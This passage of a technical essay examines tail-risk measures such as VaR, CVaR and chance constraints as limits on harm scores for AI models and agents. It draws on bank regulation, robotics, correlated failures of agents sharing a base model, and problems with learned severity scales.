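The mean is the only measure in the table with all four properties, which is a theoretical argument for the expected constraint. The importance of the last column, elicitability, is disputed. Föllmer and Weber cite Acerbi and Szekely, and also Davis, for other views on whether checking a bank's past forecasts requires it. A developer with a CVaR limit often has no competing forecasts to rank. They need an upper bound on one model's CVaR, and the certificates described earlier provide one without a scoring rule.

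### Errors in the data

The other statistical objection to CVaR is that a few wrong data points can change it greatly. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, found a conflict between subadditivity and robustness, and concluded that estimates of CVaR from past data are less robust than those of VaR.

Suppose a tester scores 10,000 outputs and mistakenly records one harmless output as 1,000,000. At α = 1%, CVaR is the average of the worst 100 scores, so it rises by about 10,000. The mean rises by 100, and VaR moves at most to the next score up in the ranking. If the scale stops at 100, the same kind of mistake can raise CVaR by at most 1 and the mean by at most 0.01.

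This objection uses Hampel's 1971 definition of robustness, which requires that a small change in the distribution of the data has only a small effect on the distribution of the estimates. Moving a tiny amount of probability counts as a small change, however far it moves. The mean and CVaR fail this test, as do other convex, law-invariant measures. Föllmer and Weber reply that such measures are meant to be sensitive to the tail. A measure that hardly changes when one false disaster is added to the data will also hardly change if the disaster is real.

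Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, reject Hampel's definition of robustness for measuring risk and replace it with degrees of robustness. For convex measures, their index runs from 0 to 1, depending on how thin the tail must be for the measure to stay finite. CVaR has an index of 1, the highest value, because it needs only a finite mean. Entropic risk has an index of 0 because it averages an exponential of the loss, and that average can be infinite even when every power of the loss has a finite average.

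VaR is also less robust than the objection implies when scores cluster at a few values. If exactly 100 of the 10,000 outputs score 100 and the rest score 0, the VaR at α = 1% is 0. Wrongly scoring one more output 100 raises the VaR to 100, while the CVaR is 100 in both cases.

Training can create this situation. Improving outputs beyond the quantile does not help meet a VaR limit, so an optimiser may leave the share of severe outputs just under α. A small shift in the prompts then pushes VaR across the gap. This is consistent with *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, a talk on financial risk, which found that optimising VaR generally gives solutions that are not robust, while optimising expected shortfall generally gives robust ones.

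### What bank regulators chose

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR at the 99% level with expected shortfall at the 97.5% level in its revised rules for market risk. In the notation used here, it moved from VaR at α = 1% to CVaR at α = 2.5%. Wang and Zitikis quote the Committee's 2016 explanation that it wanted "a more prudent capture of 'tail risk'" and enough capital during severe market stress. The passage doesn't mention subadditivity, so it supports CVaR on the simpler ground that VaR doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it.

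When losses are normal, widening the tail from 1% for VaR to 2.5% for CVaR keeps the two figures almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The gap is larger when the tail is heavier. For the Pareto tail with a = 2, CVaR at 2.5% is 26% higher than VaR at 1%. For model D, VaR at 1% is 0 and CVaR at 2.5% is 36.

The Committee knew about the statistical objections. Wang's *Robustness of risk measures in aggregation* quotes a regulatory consultation on the obstacles to moving from VaR to expected shortfall, including "any challenges in delivering robust backtesting" (checking forecasts against later losses). Regulators have also made different choices. In 2018, according to Wang's *Robustness issues on risk measures*, the Basel rules still used both measures, the European Union's rules for insurers used VaR, and the Swiss Solvency Test used expected shortfall.

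Economists also still argue about subadditivity, the axiom that VaR violates. Rau-Bredow (2019) argues in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer* that bank mergers can create extra risk, contrary to this axiom.

### From banks to robots

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) applied the axioms to robots. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit ρ(H) before using it, where H is the random cost of repairs, delays, crashes and so on. The deposit has to satisfy the agency that the owner can pay these costs. ρ(H) is therefore an amount of money again, and the researchers state the assumption that costs are monetary before any of their axioms.

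They then argue for six axioms, the four of Artzner and colleagues plus comonotonic additivity and law invariance. Subadditivity here means that the deposit for running two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, because one robot may make up for the other's failure. Comonotonic additivity makes the two amounts equal when both robots always do badly at the same time. The measures that satisfy all six are the spectral risk measures.

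Two examples show what can go wrong with other measures. The first is the mean plus the variance, which roboticists often use. One controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, depending on the disturbance it meets. Another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same four disturbances. The first is never more expensive, but it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.44, because raising the lowest cost reduces the variance. A robot that minimised this measure would choose the second controller, which violates monotonicity. (Majumdar and Pavone write that the measure satisfies only law invariance, but it is also translation invariant, since adding a constant doesn't change the variance.)

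The second example compares two sets of costs.

| Probability | Cost, first option | Cost, second option |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 2 | 1.99 |
| 20% | 3 | 10,000,000,000 |

VaR at α = 30% is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimised VaR would choose the second, risking a cost of ten billion to save one cent. The first option is safer under every coherent, law-invariant measure because its CVaR is lower at every tail fraction.

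Majumdar and Pavone begin by criticising averages, since a passenger would hardly be reassured to hear that a self-driving car doesn't crash on average. Yet the mean satisfies all six of their axioms. The worst case does too, although they remark that a car which must never crash would have to stay in the garage. They suggest choosing among the permitted measures by learning how people judge risk in the task at hand. For tasks with many steps, they add a requirement of time consistency and acknowledge that the resulting measures are harder to interpret.

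Majumdar and Pavone also ask whether researchers should drop or replace subadditivity and comonotonic additivity for some low-level control tasks. A humanoid robot, for example, might have one cost for leaning away from the vertical and another for looking away from its target. Adding the two separate risks assumes that the robot could do either task without the other, but it has to control its posture and gaze at the same time.

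## Whether the axioms fit harm scores

The axioms of risk measurement were written for losses of money, and most harm scores aren't amounts of money. Majumdar and Pavone avoided this problem by assuming that costs are monetary, but researchers who borrow their axioms can easily leave out that assumption. For example, *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists six axioms and credits them to Majumdar and Pavone without stating that costs are monetary.

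In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) ask which axioms hold for AI agents, models that act through tools, for example by making payments or editing records. They conclude that monotonicity and convexity hold, that translation invariance and positive homogeneity fail, and that subadditivity holds but brings no benefit when agents share a base model.

Monotonicity is the easiest axiom to defend, because it needs only an order from less harmful to more harmful. Law invariance, which Nagaraj and Lee don't discuss, is more doubtful. It suits a bank, which needs the same reserve for a given distribution of losses, whatever causes them. But two chatbots can have the same distribution of harm scores even if one harms users at random and the other harms only children.

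### Safeguards are not reserves

Translation invariance assumes that a unit of reserve cancels a unit of loss. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this works for capital because losses and reserves are measured in the same unit, a dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss from any source, and it can do so after the loss has happened.

A company that runs AI agents relies instead on safeguards such as human review, the ability to undo actions, and limits on what an agent may do. More review doesn't make up for a missing undo function, and each extra unit of a safeguard tends to achieve less than the one before. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, an extra unit of review lowered the 99th percentile of financial loss by $4,056 when there was little review and by $589 when there was a lot. All their figures are illustrative and describe no real system. Nagaraj and Lee replace translation invariance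 with a weaker rule, modelled on one by El Karoui and Ravanelli (2009), under which a dollar set aside lowers risk by at most a dollar.

Their strongest point concerns irreversible harm. No reserve can make leaked data secret again, so the company has to prevent the leak. The point is weaker for their main simulated catastrophe, an irrevocable payment. The company can't get the money back, but it can hold capital to cover the loss, as banks do for fraud.

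These arguments show that safeguards don't behave like cash, but not that CVaR is the wrong way to summarise the remaining harm. Adding 5 to every harm score still adds 5 to the mean, VaR and CVaR. Nagaraj and Lee use CVaR for their limits, and their proofs rely on its translation invariance and positive homogeneity.

Both axioms can also be justified without reference to money. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit moves the zero and changes the size of a degree, but it shouldn't change which of two days was warmer. Similarly, the axioms ensure that converting a harm scale from 0–1 to 1–10 changes no verdict, as long as the developer also converts the limit. Majumdar and Pavone defend positive homogeneity as a change of units.

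Nagaraj and Lee reject positive homogeneity for a different reason. Doubling the number of agents can more than double the harm, because human reviewers become overloaded. This is a good reason to measure harm again after expanding a service, but the axiom concerns doubling every score, not the number of agents. If overloaded reviewers miss more harmful actions, the distribution of H changes, and CVaR can measure the new distribution just as well as the old one.

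### Agents that fail together

Subadditivity allows for diversification, but harm offers less of it than investments do, because a safe answer to one user doesn't repair the damage to another. The axiom is still useful for setting limits. If two services have CVaRs of 10 and 20, the CVaR of their total harm is at most 30, however their failures are related. A company can therefore give each team its own limit and know that, if every team meets it, the CVaR of the total harm won't exceed the sum of the limits, provided the scores themselves can be added.

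When failures are unrelated, the true figure is usually well below 30, because both services seldom fail at once. Agents that share a base model can lose this advantage. Nagaraj and Lee suppose that a common fault, such as a bad update, occurs with probability p and does harm M through every agent. Each agent also does some independent harm, with mean μ. As the number of agents grows, the independent parts average out, and the CVaR of the average harm per agent approaches

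Mp/α + μ, for p ≤ α.

With M = 100, p = 0.1% and α = 1%, the common fault adds 10 to this CVaR but only 0.1 to the mean. Adding more agents doesn't reduce the increase in CVaR. VaR at the same α approaches μ, so it doesn't reflect the fault.

Nagaraj and Lee's simulation shows some diversification benefit for agents that share a base model, although they write that such agents earn "zero diversification credit". A single agent needed a reserve of $2,245. The reserve per agent fell to $782 with 256 agents on a shared model and to $153 with 256 independent agents.

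Developers can't detect this problem with limits on single outputs. Suppose that 1,000 companies each ask a chatbot one question a day, and every answer has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If failures are independent, about one company a day gets a harmful answer. If they all come from a shared fault, every company gets a harmful answer on one day in 1,000, and no company gets one on the other days. The mean, violation rate and CVaR of a single answer are the same in both cases. Similarly, when Nagaraj and Lee raised the correlation in their simulation from 0.55 to 0.80, it still met all their limits on a single session. A developer worried about shared faults needs a separate limit on total harm over a day or across customers.

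How much failures coincide in practice is uncertain. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model. Ten forecasters with correlation ρ are equivalent to about 10/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones, so ten of these agents are equivalent to about 1.4. Using models from different vendors may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. However, that paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an unforeseeable event gives every model a similar error, and two models that always answered "50%" would have a correlation of 1.

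*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that whether agreement between models counts as excessive depends on the baseline, and on which models and questions the researchers choose. Models that all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than chance predicts, even if nothing else connects them.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a more careful baseline, which allows for wrong answers that most models tend to choose. The study compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, counting two models as more different when compressing their texts together saved less space. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Diversity seems to help, although even very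 different models share some errors. The baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so hard questions may still explain part of the agreement. All these studies count wrong answers rather than harmful ones, which may coincide more or less often.

Insurers face the same question. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites a specialist at the insurance broker Aon, who said insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but can't easily price correlated losses from a failure at an AI provider. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), three providers hold 80% of the market, and a flaw in one provider's model could quickly reach every application built on it. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) adds that buying from several vendors doesn't diversify this risk if they all use the same underlying model. It also notes that the same error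 can cause different losses at different companies.

### When a tail limit makes a chance constraint redundant

Nagaraj and Lee also show that a CVaR limit can make a separate chance constraint unnecessary. In their example, an agent can make catastrophic payments of at least τ = $50,000. The company sets two limits:

- The CVaR of financial loss in the worst 1% of sessions must be at most $2,500.
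- The probability of a catastrophic loss of τ or more must be at most ε = 0.1%.

The company can buy review, an undo function and prevention. Prevention makes the dangerous payment impossible. The model assumes that separate losses add up, and that review and undoing shrink recoverable losses exponentially. Only prevention affects catastrophes. Both limits must hold under every attack scenario on a finite list.

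If p is the probability of a catastrophe in the worst scenario, then without prevention

CVaR_α ≥ τ · min(1, p/α).

With p = 0.59% and α = 1%, the bound is about $29,700, so no amount of review or undoing can meet the limit of $2,500. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that this conclusion assumes review can't stop a catastrophe. If review stops a share q of catastrophes, the bound is multiplied by 1 − q. The simulated CVaR without prevention was about $148,000, so review would have to stop more than 98% of catastrophes to meet the limit.

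With prevention, the CVaR limit requires the company to remove 99.15% of the catastrophic loss, whereas the chance constraint requires only 90.37%. Any company that meets the CVaR limit therefore meets the chance constraint too.

The ceiling αc/t from the earlier comparison of guarantees gives the same result with fewer assumptions. A CVaR limit of c = $2,500 at α = 1% keeps the probability of losing $50,000 or more at or below 0.05%, which is half of ε. This holds for any non-negative loss, whatever the safeguards do. In general, the CVaR limit makes the chance constraint redundant whenever

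αc/τ ≤ ε.

At τ = $20,000 the ceiling is 0.125%, so the company might need the chance constraint again. Nagaraj and Lee also warn that lowering the threshold can make the constraint necessary. They say narrowing the tail can too, but if c stays fixed, a narrower tail makes the CVaR limit stricter, which should make the chance constraint less likely to be needed.

### Stretching the top of the scale

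These calculations use dollars. Scores learned from comparisons have much less meaningful units, because people only say which of two answers is more harmful. Turning those choices into distances between scores requires an assumption about how people's judgements vary. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the standard formula follows from assuming logistic noise with a scale of one. Assuming another kind of noise would put the same answers at different distances from one another.

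In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give an example in which nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. A score fitted to these choices would treat the two improvements as equally large. The paper proves that no method that uses only comparisons can always find the best model, because comparisons don't show how much an improvement on one prompt matters relative to a loss on another.

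This may not matter for choosing the best answer to a prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that this task only requires scores that rank the answers correctly. Limits on the mean and CVaR also require the right distances between scores.

Suppose model J scores 60 on 2% of its outputs, model K scores 100 on 1%, and all other outputs score 0. Stretching the scale above 60 so that 100 becomes 1,000 doesn't change the order of the outputs.

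| Measure | J, original | K, original | J, stretched | K, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 10 |
| CVaR of worst 2% | 60 | 50 | 60 | 500 |
| VaR at α = 0.5% | 60 | 100 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Share above 50 | 2% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

K has the lower mean and CVaR on the original scale, but J has the lower mean and CVaR on the stretched scale. The order by VaR stays the same, and so do the violation rates if the threshold moves with the scale. For example, a threshold of 80 on the original scale becomes 530 if the stretch is even.

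*Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (Bellini and Liebrich, 2026) describes this difference formally. Computing a quantile before or after any continuous, strictly increasing change of scale gives the same result. For the mean, this holds only if the change moves the zero or changes the unit, and for entropic risk, only if it moves the zero.

A chance constraint is therefore the better choice when a score gives only the order of severity. But someone still has to judge severity to choose τ. K has fewer violations than J when τ = 50 but more when τ = 80.

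Comparisons create another problem that a chance constraint doesn't solve. People usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the zero of a learned score is arbitrary for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Suppose two prompts are equally common. One model's answers score 4 and 0, and another's score 0 and 3. Adding 5 to every score for the second prompt leaves all the comparisons unchanged, but the first model's answers now score 4 and 5, and the second's score 0 and 8.

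The second model's mean is still 0.5 lower than the first's, because the shift adds the same amount to both means. But its worst score, which was lower than the first model's before the shift, is now higher. The ranking by pooled CVaR at α = 50% reverses in the same way. Only the second model now exceeds a single threshold of 6, which neither model exceeded before. Chance constraints and pooled CVaR limits thus need scores that are comparable across prompts, while rankings by the mean or by the average of per-prompt CVaRs don't change under these shifts.

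Safe/unsafe labels, like those used for Pandit and colleagues' classifier, can provide a common reference point. Under their labels, an answer is unsafe if it could assist misuse, whatever the user intended. The classifier matched human safety judgements about 92% of the time. Such labels are enough for a chance constraint on unsafe answers, but they don't measure how much worse one unsafe answer is than another.

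### Scores in real units

If H counts dollars, injuries or exposed records, a developer can't stretch the top of the scale at will, and CVaR's sensitivity to the size of the worst losses becomes an advantage. Nagaraj and Lee first applied the $2,500 limit to VaR at α = 1%, and a moderate amount of review and undoing was enough to meet it. When they applied the same limit to CVaR, no amount they tried was enough, because CVaR included rare losses of around $80,000 each that hadn't affected VaR.

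Whitfill and Slocum suggest money as a unit for answers that have no obvious price. They collected more than 25,000 judgements from five people, who said how much they would pay to get the better of two answers. Naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. Some of that gap may arise because scores from comparisons aren't on the same scale as the payments.

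The method gives more information about severity than a rating from 1 to 5, where a 5 isn't necessarily five times as severe as a 1. But the payments were hypothetical, and the researchers propose dividing each person's amounts by the spread of that person's amounts, so the results are no longer in dollars. The amount someone would pay for a better chatbot answer is also a poor measure of the damage a bad answer does to other people, and a CVaR limit on severe harm would need estimates of that damage.

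### Several kinds of harm at once

An agent can lose money, leak data and break rules in the same session. The simplest approach is to limit a weighted sum of these harms. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that most work on training with several objectives uses weighted sums, and that conflicts between the objectives can make training less stable. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single score hides trade-offs that depend on context. Nagaraj and Lee object that no defensible exchange rate converts an exposed customer record into dollars, and that choosing one "hides a value judgement inside a constant".

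One way to defend a weighted score is to show that the weights hardly matter. *MoMHa* (2026) presents a method for improving the software around a language model, and judges it on accuracy, safety and the number of tokens used. The researchers also ranked 14 variants using several other ways of combining these measures. Their method came first on synthetic tasks every time and never fell below third on real-world tasks. But if the order of two models depends on which reasonable weights are used, someone has to decide which weights are right.

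Setting a separate limit for each kind of harm, as the filters of Joshi and colleagues do, avoids mixing units. It also lets a company forbid one kind altogether, whereas under a weighted score a large enough improvement elsewhere can always offset another leak. However, separate limits are rigid. With limits of 10 on two kinds of harm, a model that scores 9.9 and 9.9 passes, while one that scores 0 and 10.1 fails.

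Separate limits don't remove exchange rates between harms either. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, loosening the data exposure limit by one unit saves 0.48 units of safeguard cost, and loosening the rule-breaking limit by one unit saves 0.30. A company that is content with both limits in effect treats a unit of data exposure as 1.6 times as bad as a unit of rule-breaking.

Nagaraj and Lee's own proposal is a **set-valued risk measure**. Its value is the set of all combinations of safeguards that make the remaining harm acceptable:

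ρ(X) = {m : X(m) is acceptable}.

Here m lists the amount of each safeguard, and X(m) lists the harms that remain. In a simulation with two safeguards, 53% of the tested combinations were acceptable, and 38% were acceptable against an attacker 1.5 times as strong. Below a certain amount of review, no amount of undoing was enough. A single risk number would show that one combination fails, whereas the set of acceptable combinations shows that the company can't fix the problem by adding more of the same safeguard.

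The set is a useful picture for people who have to choose safeguards, but in the worked examples it adds little beyond separate limits. Those examples set a limit on each kind of harm and a chance constraint on catastrophes, and the set contains exactly the combinations that meet them. A company must still choose one of these combinations, and Nagaraj and Lee choose the cheapest.
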